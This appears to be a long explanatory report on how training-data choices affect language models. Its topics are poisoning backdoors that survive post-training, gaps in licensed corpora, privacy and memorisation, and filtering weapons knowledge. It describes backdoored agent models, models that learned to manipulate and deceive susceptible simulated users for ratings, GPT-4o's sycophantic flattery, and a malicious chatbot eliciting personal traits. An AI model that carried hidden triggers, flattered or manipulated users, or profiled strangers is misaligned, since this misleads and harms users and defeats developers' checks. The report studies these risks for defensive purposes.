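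Backdoors can be more durable than planted opinions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests models meant to act as agents, with poisoned text at a rate of 0.1%, a far larger share than in the 250-document study. One of two ways of writing the planted text produced a backdoor that survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other was much weaker. Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of samples, and they matched clean models on a test of ordinary ability. The behaviour was also rare straight after pretraining, before the models had learned the chat format in which it would appear.

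Post-training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), planted examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the resulting models almost never showed the unwanted behaviour. Later reinforcement learning on harmless tasks made the behaviour more common. A developer who checks for a backdoor before that stage could therefore miss it and release the affected model.

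## What does a model lose when its sources are restricted?

A rule that excludes unlicensed or tampered text from a corpus also excludes other text. The losses follow a pattern because the permitted sources are mostly libraries, governments, scientific journals and software projects, which collect some kinds of writing but not others.

### What the permitted sources leave out

Restricted corpora contain little about recent events, because copyright lasts for decades and few newspapers give their articles away. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues gathered news from only 20 outlets. After filtering, this news came to about 0.3 of the corpus's 1,838 gigabytes. They repeated it six times in training, and it still made up only 0.04% of the text. About half of the corpus as a whole dates from 2020 or later, but nearly two-thirds of the raw collection is computer code.

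Everyday speech is scarce in openly licensed data too. People converse mostly on social media and in private messages, and they rarely attach an open licence to what they write there. The Common Pile relies instead on answers from StackExchange, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, and transcripts of YouTube videos. Ordinary web corpora also lack some of this speech. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl omits pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media.

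Informal know-how, such as how to patch a bicycle tyre, tends to appear in blogs, tutorials and hobby sites, whose writers rarely think about licences. Institutions record more formal knowledge. The filtered Common Pile has 661 gigabytes of patents and 0.08 gigabytes from Foodista, a recipe site.

The shortage is worse in smaller languages. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes the open part of the training data for GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch model. The team collected 36 billion tokens of Dutch, compared with 207 billion of English. Documents from municipal councils make up 39% of the Dutch text, and much of the rest comes from courts, ministries and archives. To add informal speech, the team machine-translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch, which produced 6.2 billion tokens. The team warns that language-detection filters may narrow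 the Dutch further by giving dialects a low score and discarding them, so people inspect borderline samples and adjust the threshold for each dataset.

Some social groups are missing because they had less chance to publish or because fewer people wrote about them. The open web is also unbalanced, since younger men write a disproportionate amount of it. Privacy rules can add to the problem. When van Oort and colleagues turned entries from Wikidata, an open database of facts, into Dutch sentences, they left out anyone without a Wikipedia page. This protects private individuals, but Wikipedia covers more men than women and more Westerners than people from former colonies.

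### How much the gaps cost

To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. They compared it with five models of the same size and training budget, all trained on unlicensed text.

| Test | What it asks for | Comma (%) | The five other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 36.5 | 11.1–27.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 52.8 | 42.8–50.8 |
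| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 42.4 | 27.8–45.2 |
| PIQA | practical ways to do physical tasks | 70.8 | 76.0–78.0 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next in an everyday scene | 62.6 | 70.3–77.6 |
| Average of 11 tests | | 54.7 | 48.6–54.5 |

Comma's average score is slightly higher than the other models', but it does worse on HellaSwag, which tests reasoning about everyday situations. This fits the gaps in its corpus, since HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text about hobbies, sport and similar topics. The other models differ from Comma in more than their data, so a smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence. The team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on different corpora. The model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered web corpus, scored 48.2% on HellaSwag, compared with 39.9% for the one trained on the Common Pile. Both scored 38.0% on science questions.

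More training on the same text did little to close the gap. A second version of Comma, trained on two trillion tokens, scored only 64.4% on HellaSwag, while three other models trained on as many tokens scored between 73.4% and 76.2%. The filtered corpus holds only about 460 billion tokens, going by the team's ratio of tokens to gigabytes, so the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion. Qwen3 8B, included by Kandpal and colleagues for reference, trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored 77.0% on MMLU. A restricted corpus of this size can therefore match web text for modest amounts of training, but its developers run out of new text long before they reach the token counts of recent models.

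A model loses more when its corpus is restricted by date. Levine and colleagues compared talkie, their model trained on text from before 1931, with a "modern twin" that had the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on FineWeb. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy but much worse on knowledge. Many of the questions concern things that didn't exist in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap.

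The team suspects that the other half comes from the choice of subjects in old publications and from poor scans. Poor scans can account for a lot, since models learn only about 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from human transcription. Some knowledge gaps in a model trained on library books may therefore come from misread pages, and better transcription could fix those without adding any new sources.

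### Paying for copyrighted text

After publishers asked for compensation, Norway's Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library for evidence of copyrighted text's value to language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting Mímir project. The team trained one model on 40 billion words that excluded publishers' books and newspapers, and another on 82 billion words that included them. Both models had 7 billion parameters and the same amount of training. The second model scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 tasks in Norwegian.

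The team then gave the first model extra training on one type of text at a time. Newspapers improved its score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The model without copyrighted text apparently had no extra training, so part of these gains may come from training for longer. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues note that they lacked good tests for skills such as creative writing.

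The benefit of copyrighted text nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Perhaps Mistral had already learned from so much text that more made little difference. Or it may have trained on similar copyrighted material, in which case the starting weights already included the benefit. Nobody outside the company can check this because the training corpus isn't public.

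After seeing the results, some rights holders wanted to reinterpret the agreements covering even the supposedly free text. The team couldn't release its main models as planned, so it released versions trained without about a billion words of newspapers. These versions did about as well. On 10 August 2026, Norway's National Library launched models trained on copyrighted newspapers, and the government funded compensation for the papers, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026), from the Norwegian media businesses' association Mediebedriftene, describes the models as free to use.

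Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-NL's public corpus has little recent information about the world compared with web corpora. They excluded even Wikipedia because of its share-alike licence, and replaced it with 1.3 billion tokens of sentences based on Wikidata, which they rate below human writing in quality. GPT-NL therefore also trains on about 25 billion Dutch tokens licensed from news publishers and other partners. The developers will publish only metadata about this licensed text, so outsiders can't inspect about two-fifths of the Dutch text, including the part that supplies most of the recent knowledge. The team intends GPT-NL to work mainly from documents supplied at run time, which would make gaps in its stored knowledge less important.

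### Whom the harm filters remove

Filters that remove harmful text can also change which people a corpus mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of English pages from Common Crawl. They looked for named people, used Wikidata to find each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

The word list used to filter the C4 corpus removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from former colonies or from minorities with roots there, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at more than twice the rate for men, though they removed less than 1% of mentions of any group. The third, Google's Perspective, removed mentions of each group at almost the same rate. Stranisci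 and Hardmeier conclude that harm-reduction filters make vulnerable groups even less visible in training data.

The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but the effect is small compared with the existing imbalance. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, and on the study's figures the word list would lower that to about 21.2%. Some removals were intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women. Other removals look like mistakes. The most common matches for a second word list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so that list would discard many ordinary sentences about the history of slavery.

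Filters that select for "quality" had the opposite effect and removed more mentions of men than of women. One that favours pages similar to those popular on Reddit discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69% of the sentences the harm filters had flagged, so it can't replace them. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata. It also didn't involve training any models, so it can't show whether the missing mentions would change a model's answers.

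### What publishers' opt-outs remove

Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file on the day its crawler visits, so pages it collected before an owner objected stay in the archive. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed such pages from the FineWeb-Edu corpus by applying the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to every document. This cut 8% of the tokens, and the sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health.

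The team trained otherwise identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on the full and reduced corpora. Their average scores on general knowledge were 42.5% and 42.8%, so honouring the opt-outs did not measurably lower performance. The team then removed all the text from 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6%.

The model's general knowledge stayed intact partly because other sites republish the news. Before the opt-outs, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* page, and afterwards 0.267% still did. These copies also mean that the newspaper's opt-out worked only in part. Some knowledge did disappear with the originals, since the model trained on the reduced corpus answered 27.5% of questions about *Times* articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on the full corpus.

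Opt-outs don't affect all languages equally. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied opt-outs to older pages as well when they built the Swiss model Apertus, and they report that English lost more tokens than the other languages.

More recently, Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, counted websites instead of text, checking 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. Only 0.70% of German sites and 3.82% of Czech ones opted out of AI training, but the rate was 31.3% among the 131 German sites in a list of the world's 10,000 most popular. Counting sites can therefore understate how much widely read text the opt-outs cover. Lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl also miss many sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, the opt-out rate was 2.9% on such a list and 4.3% in a random sample of registered domains.

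Many website owners didn't choose to opt out of AI training themselves. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, opts them out by default, and this setting accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Lawenda suggests that such defaults could reduce the text available in smaller languages, but the survey didn't measure this.

Sites that opt out may be more reliable than those that don't. Lawenda cites a study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues in which 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Restrictions are more likely to remove rare facts than common ones, because fewer pages contain them. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that removing every question whose source page belonged to a publisher that had opted out eliminated 30.4% of the questions in a factual test. A model might still answer those questions correctly, because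 other pages may contain the same facts.

*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) makes a theoretical case that the open web will get worse. It models publishers who can either stay open to an AI search engine or block it. Blocking has a fixed cost, and among publishers that block, the better ones earn more. As AI search takes more of the value of open pages, every publisher stays open until a threshold is reached. Beyond it, the best publishers leave first, and the average quality of the open web falls. This prediction depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiments of early 2025 neither confirm it nor rule it out. They show only that enough other text remained at the time to make up for what had gone.

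### Gaps that matter for safety

Most of these gaps make a model less useful without making it dangerous. It matters more if the model can no longer recognise a hazard, and there is some direct evidence of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that removing toxic text from pretraining made models worse at identifying toxicity. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum may therefore need to keep some of the text that the forum bans. (Developers sometimes remove dangerous knowledge on purpose, which raises different questions.)

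The effect has also been measured in medicine. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.7 trillion tokens in total and, late in training, restored medical pages from sites that had opted out. The model's score on biomedical research questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a mixed set of health and science questions rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. A shorter training run showed no consistent gain. Honouring opt-outs also made models somewhat worse at spotting facts altered to mislead, which could matter if people use the models to check claims.

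Linking these scores to actual harm is conjecture. Comma's low score on PIQA might mean that it would miss a dangerous mixture of household cleaners, but the test doesn't measure that. A model trained on little everyday speech might fail to understand a slang name for a drug or a threat made in dialect, but none of these studies tested either case.

What a model loses depends on the type of restriction. A model limited to text from before 1931 could not have learned from its permitted sources that thalidomide, a drug first sold in the 1950s, harms unborn babies. A model limited to openly licensed text could have learned this, because the Common Pile, a dataset of such text, includes 147 gigabytes of medical articles from PubMed Central. A search tool can supply a missing warning at run time, but only if the model runs a relevant search or the user knows to ask for one.

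## What does excluding consumer data change for privacy and behaviour?

A developer that excludes consumers' chats and messages gives up much of the everyday speech missing from restricted corpora. In return, it can guarantee its customers that the model cannot memorise a private chat that never reached it in any form. If someone tells only a chatbot about a diagnosis, and the company keeps that conversation out of every stage of training, nobody can later recover it from the model's weights.

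A company that has another model reword its customers' chats before training has not excluded them, because models can learn personal details from paraphrases. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained some models on biographies of invented people and others on paraphrases of the same biographies. The models trained on paraphrases could still supply the personal details. When the biographies appeared many times in the training data and the tester gave only a name, the larger of these models did better than one trained on exact copies.

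Excluding consumer chats from training guarantees only that the model isn't trained on them. The company may still keep the chats on its servers, where employees, hackers or a court could gain access to them. The guarantee also doesn't cover personal data from other sources, or what a model can infer from a prompt.

### How much models memorise

A model has memorised a text if it stores the text so closely that someone can extract it, meaning get the model to reproduce it. In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

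Models don't have room to memorise most of what they train on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as the Llama 3 models did, it would have room for about 0.002 bits per token. (The team measured models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation.)

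How much models memorise varies widely by model and by book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced more than 70% of the same novel without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

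A private message may appear on the web only once, unlike a famous novel, which is quoted widely. To test how much repetition matters for personal data, Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into pretraining data between 1 and 256 times each. The biographies included details such as a birthday, a university and an email address. With 16 copies, a model with 8 billion parameters supplied a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy when the tester already knew most of the others. Accuracy was much lower when the tester knew only the name.

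The size of the corpus and the point in training at which the biographies appeared also affected memorisation. Models memorised less when the same biographies were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. When the team planted them only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end. Planting them only in the last quarter made them easier to extract than spreading them throughout.

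This is a reason to think that tests of pretraining understate the risk from consumer chats, which developers often use in post-training, near the end of the training process. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models memorised personal data that appeared only in their inputs, the text a model reads but does not learn to write. In a chat, that would be the user's messages. How often a detail appeared poorly predicted whether the model memorised it.

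There is also evidence that researchers have overestimated the problem. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that many apparent leaks are guesses based on clues in the prompt. They tested three models on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' own training data, in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens preceding each item, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. For the email addresses it completed, the prompt had already revealed about 90% of the address on average, by the team's measure. If a page mentions Jane Smith, for example, "jane.smith@gmail.com" is easy to guess. When the prompt revealed less than half of the address, the success rate was close to zero. With strong enough hints, the model could also complete addresses that were not in its training data.

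Both studies found that someone who starts with little information extracts little, so they conflict less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues tested only pretraining, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their result is reassuring about memorisation but less so about privacy, because correctly guessing an address reveals it just as much as reciting a memorised one, and excluding the address from training would not have prevented the guess.

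Developers also audit their own models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google's Gemma 3 models memorised long passages at a much lower rate than earlier models, and that an automatic scanner found no personal information in the memorised text. Google takes this to mean that any personal information was too rare for the test to detect, so the models may still have memorised some.

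### Personal data in public corpora

A model that has never trained on customer chats has probably still trained on the public web, which contains a great deal of personal data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, used software to flag likely personal documents, and checked the results by eye.

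They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers. They also found 168 CVs and cover letters that they could match to real people's online profiles, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents in the whole collection. The estimate is low because the search missed some CVs and the team left out anyone it could not find online. Some of the CVs gave home addresses, disabilities or criminal records. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

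CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. Deleting the original picture doesn't necessarily protect people either, since many of the CVs came from image-hosting sites, and 20 of the 168 appeared on more than one site.

The audit shows what is in the data but not what a model trained on it would reveal. Nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models have trained on CommonPool, but it overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an older collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Language models train on text, but much of that text comes from the Common Crawl archive, which is also the source of CommonPool and LAION-5B.

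### Traits inferred from a prompt

A model can also infer facts about someone who appears nowhere in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an anonymous forum comment about a "nasty intersection" where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this kind of right turn from the left-hand lane.

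The team collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled the writers' traits by hand. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked about eight traits, including age, income, place of birth and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95%. The researchers estimate that using a model costs about 1/100 as much as using a person and takes about 1/240 of the time. However, the accuracy figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which nobody checked with the Reddit users.

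The team checked for memorised comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations, so the models were not relying on memorised information about these users. Removing names and places from the comments with commercial anonymising software didn't solve the problem, because the models also used slang and other small clues. In 2024 Hanna Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 models and more than 7,800 synthetic comments and reached the same conclusions.

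No restriction on training data could prevent a model from inferring personal traits without making it ignorant of ordinary facts, such as where people make hook turns. Protection has to come at run time, for example from a model that refuses to profile strangers, but most of the models tested in 2023 did not refuse. The team also showed, with simulated users, that a malicious chatbot could steer a friendly conversation towards questions whose answers reveal such traits.

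### People in other users' data

Chatbots receive details about people who don't use them, both through ordinary questions and through mailboxes connected to an agent. Someone who asks for advice about a divorce describes a spouse, and someone who uploads a CV may include referees' phone numbers. The CVs in CommonPool also contained fathers' names and children's birth dates.

People discussed in other users' chats depend on those users' settings. Suppose five friends each discuss the same woman with a chatbot, and each independently has a 30% chance of allowing training. The chance that at least one of the conversations can be used for training is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, whatever setting she chooses. A commitment to exclude all such chats would reduce that chance to zero.

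One person's choice about sharing data can also affect strangers' privacy. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text containing email addresses that each appeared only once. Adding more people's addresses increased the memorisation of other addresses by up to about 7.5 times. The team also found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only later, after the model had trained on similar ones. When the team removed the overlapping text and retrained, all but 10 of these cases disappeared.

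After the team deleted some people's addresses and retrained the model, other people's addresses became extractable. One user's opt-out could therefore make another user's data slightly less safe. The main experiments used GPT-2-XL, a small, old model, and text containing many addresses, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unclear.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

The GDPR, Europe's privacy law, applies to personal data, so it matters whether a trained model contains any. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, even if the developer trained it on personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle the question for all of Europe, and the Board adopted its answer on 17 December 2024.

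Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*), so regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

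A developer can't pass just by excluding its customers' chats, because data about people on the public web are personal data too. On the other hand, a model could pass and still infer a stranger's age and income from a few comments, since the tests concern people whose data went into training. (The GDPR would still apply to whoever put the comments into the prompt.)

Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models* explains that if a developer processed personal data unlawfully during training, later use of the model may also be unlawful, unless the developer has made the model anonymous. The EDPB's opinion on AI models does not cover special category data, such as health records, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

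National regulators must take "utmost account" of the opinion in specific cases, according to Jambert and De Cicco's *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (2025). So far, its influence is easier to see in advice than in rulings. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) refers to the opinion and describes a voluntary process in which the regulator reviews AI products before their European launch. Published decisions that apply the anonymity tests to a particular model are hard to find, so it is unclear how small a risk has to be to count as insignificant. The answer will depend largely on how much regulators assume an attacker already knows. The models in *Hubble*, for example, would seem much less safe against an attacker who knew most of a person's biography than against one who had only a name.

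In 2024, before the opinion, the Irish regulator went to the High Court to stop X from training Grok on personal data. X agreed to permanently stop using data from its users in the European Economic Area for this purpose and to delete the datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Deleting the datasets doesn't settle whether a model already trained on them still contains personal data.

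### Training on users' approval

Consumer data can also change how a model behaves, and users' ratings may affect behaviour more than the text they write. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a developer who rewards a model for users' approval may make it sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and endorses their mistakes.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose a developer gives each answer a main score *m* for accuracy and helpfulness and an approval score *a* from users, then trains the model to maximise (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*, where *w* is the weight on approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 on *m* and 0.5 on *a*, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total until *w* reaches one third, and the flattering answer has the higher total beyond that, even though the answers and users' opinions of them are the same.

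Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

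OpenAI's tests had missed the model's sycophancy. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users to compare their reactions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

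This account doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the fault. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company has not published a comparison with the same update without the new reward.

Controlled experiments make the explanation more plausible. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings like therapy-like conversations and booking help. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average rating would hardly reveal the problem. Using another model to filter out bad examples helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in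 others. Real users might react differently from simulated ones, but the experiment isolates the effect of feedback, which the GPT-4o case can't do.

Excluding consumers' ratings would remove this pressure, but a model can also learn flattery from training on paid raters' comparisons of answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

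### Learning from users without training on their data

Looking at consumer data is also one of the best ways to discover that a model is misbehaving. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. After releasing the GPT-4o update, it monitored early usage and user feedback for two days, and by that Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. User ratings helped reveal the fault, though they had probably helped cause it too. A company that never looked at its users' chats would find such failures more slowly, and would have trouble noticing people who use its model for fraud.

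A developer can study chats without training a model on them. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises each conversation without private details and groups similar summaries together. Clio discards groups that are too small, so analysts see general patterns rather than individual chats. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. This kind of monitoring still reduces privacy, since a program reads every conversation it analyses.

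Monitoring customers' chats can affect what a model learns even if the chats are excluded from its training data. If analysts discover that a model gives bad advice about debt, the developer may write new training examples about debt. Users' approval can also influence a model that isn't trained on their ratings. OpenAI used an A/B test to help decide whether to release the GPT-4o update, and a company that always releases the version its users like best will tend to choose the more flattering one.

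## Does removing dangerous material keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities?

Developers also leave text out of training because of what a model could learn from it, such as how to make a biological weapon. They can instead train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and determined users find prompts that get around the refusals. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. A model that never learned the material can't provide it until somebody trains the model on it. Researchers call the amount of training needed to add the missing knowledge the model's tamper resistance.

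Most of the experiments test for a stand-in rather than real weapons expertise. The stand-in may be harmless facts that a weapons expert would also know, or a whole ordinary subject such as medicine.

### How a staged filter works

The largest of these experiments comes from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a web corpus of about 410 million documents to remove biology relevant to weapons. Reading every document carefully would have cost too much, so they filtered in two stages.

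In the first stage, a program searches each document for terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model compiled from research papers that experts had selected as relevant. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, 91.58% of the total, stay in the corpus without further checks. In the second stage, a classifier scores the remaining documents and rejects those that score above a threshold. This stage can keep documents that contain several of the terms but teach nothing dangerous, such as a page of public-health advice.

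The classifier learned from almost 200,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the experts' examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear on the web in lectures or exams, so the team had another model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the examples. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train one model.

A developer can also skip the second stage and remove every document the word list catches. The team's "strong" filter did this and removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. Its "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where the filter removed 4.96% of documents.

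### What the filter's errors cost

On the team's test set, the word list caught 98% of the targeted documents (its recall), and 44% of the documents it removed were targets (its precision).

Suppose a filter with these scores removes 8% of the documents in a corpus. Of the removed documents, 44% are targeted material, which is about 3.5% of the corpus. The rest, about 4.5% of the corpus, are harmless. The filter catches 98% of the targeted documents, so the ones it misses make up about 0.07% of the corpus. In a corpus of 410 million documents, the developer would lose about 18 million harmless documents and keep nearly 300,000 targeted ones.

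The losses in the pretraining corpus were probably different, because the test set didn't resemble the web. About 36% of the test documents were targets and many of the others were biology papers, so the word list flagged roughly 80% of the test set but only 8.42% of the corpus. A more lenient version of the two-stage filter, which removed only documents the classifier scored above 0.5, took out 0.94% of the corpus. If those were exactly the targets the word list had caught, about nine in ten of the documents the word list removed were harmless, or 7.5% of the corpus. The targets it missed would make up only about 0.02% of the corpus.

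O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text rather than too little. That is sensible for a general chatbot, but a company building a model for hospitals might prefer the opposite, since much of the harmless text removed is presumably about biology and medicine.

### What the filtered models didn't know

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data filtering. It then tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge.

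Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, and for about a third of the questions, three other language models all picked the correct answer without seeing the question. The team dropped that third. It also ran a second version of the test that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, without showing it the options together.

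| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Answers scored separately (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the second version. On multiple choice, they scored around ten points above chance, so either they still had some of the knowledge or they were using clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such clues caused a similar gap in another of their tests.

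Filtering lowered the average score on general tests by at most about half a point, and the model with the weak filter scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter barely lowered it.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps, each an update of the weights, on 305 million tokens from the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. One of those methods is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It soon stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect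 on what the filtered models knew. This is good evidence that circuit breaking hides knowledge that the filtered models never had.

Teaching the models falsehoods didn't add to the protection. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts and mixed these versions into the midtraining data. The filtered models often scored higher on the test afterwards, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

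These models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no chat training. The test also covers only facts, so a low score shows that a model lacks certain facts. Making a weapon takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions about virology, so even a high score would not show that a model is dangerous.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic that compared six ways of detecting harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled examples, so they tested the detectors on documents that language models had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given instructions on what to look for, did best. Running it over the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned for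 the job.

Chen and colleagues also combined the two, using Sonnet as a second stage. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. They suggest that real web pages differ from the artificial documents used to test the detectors. If so, a classifier's test results alone are weak evidence of what the filtered model will know.

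With the small classifier alone, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction because it counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and all of it on the other version, although the two teams used different sets of questions.

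At the chosen threshold, the filtered model showed no significant loss on prose, code, science or general knowledge. Results for mathematics varied across thresholds. The experiment didn't test how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

An article about growing lettuce indoors may include one sentence about food poisoning. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering only the offending tokens. In one version, the model reads those tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, each one is replaced with a placeholder.

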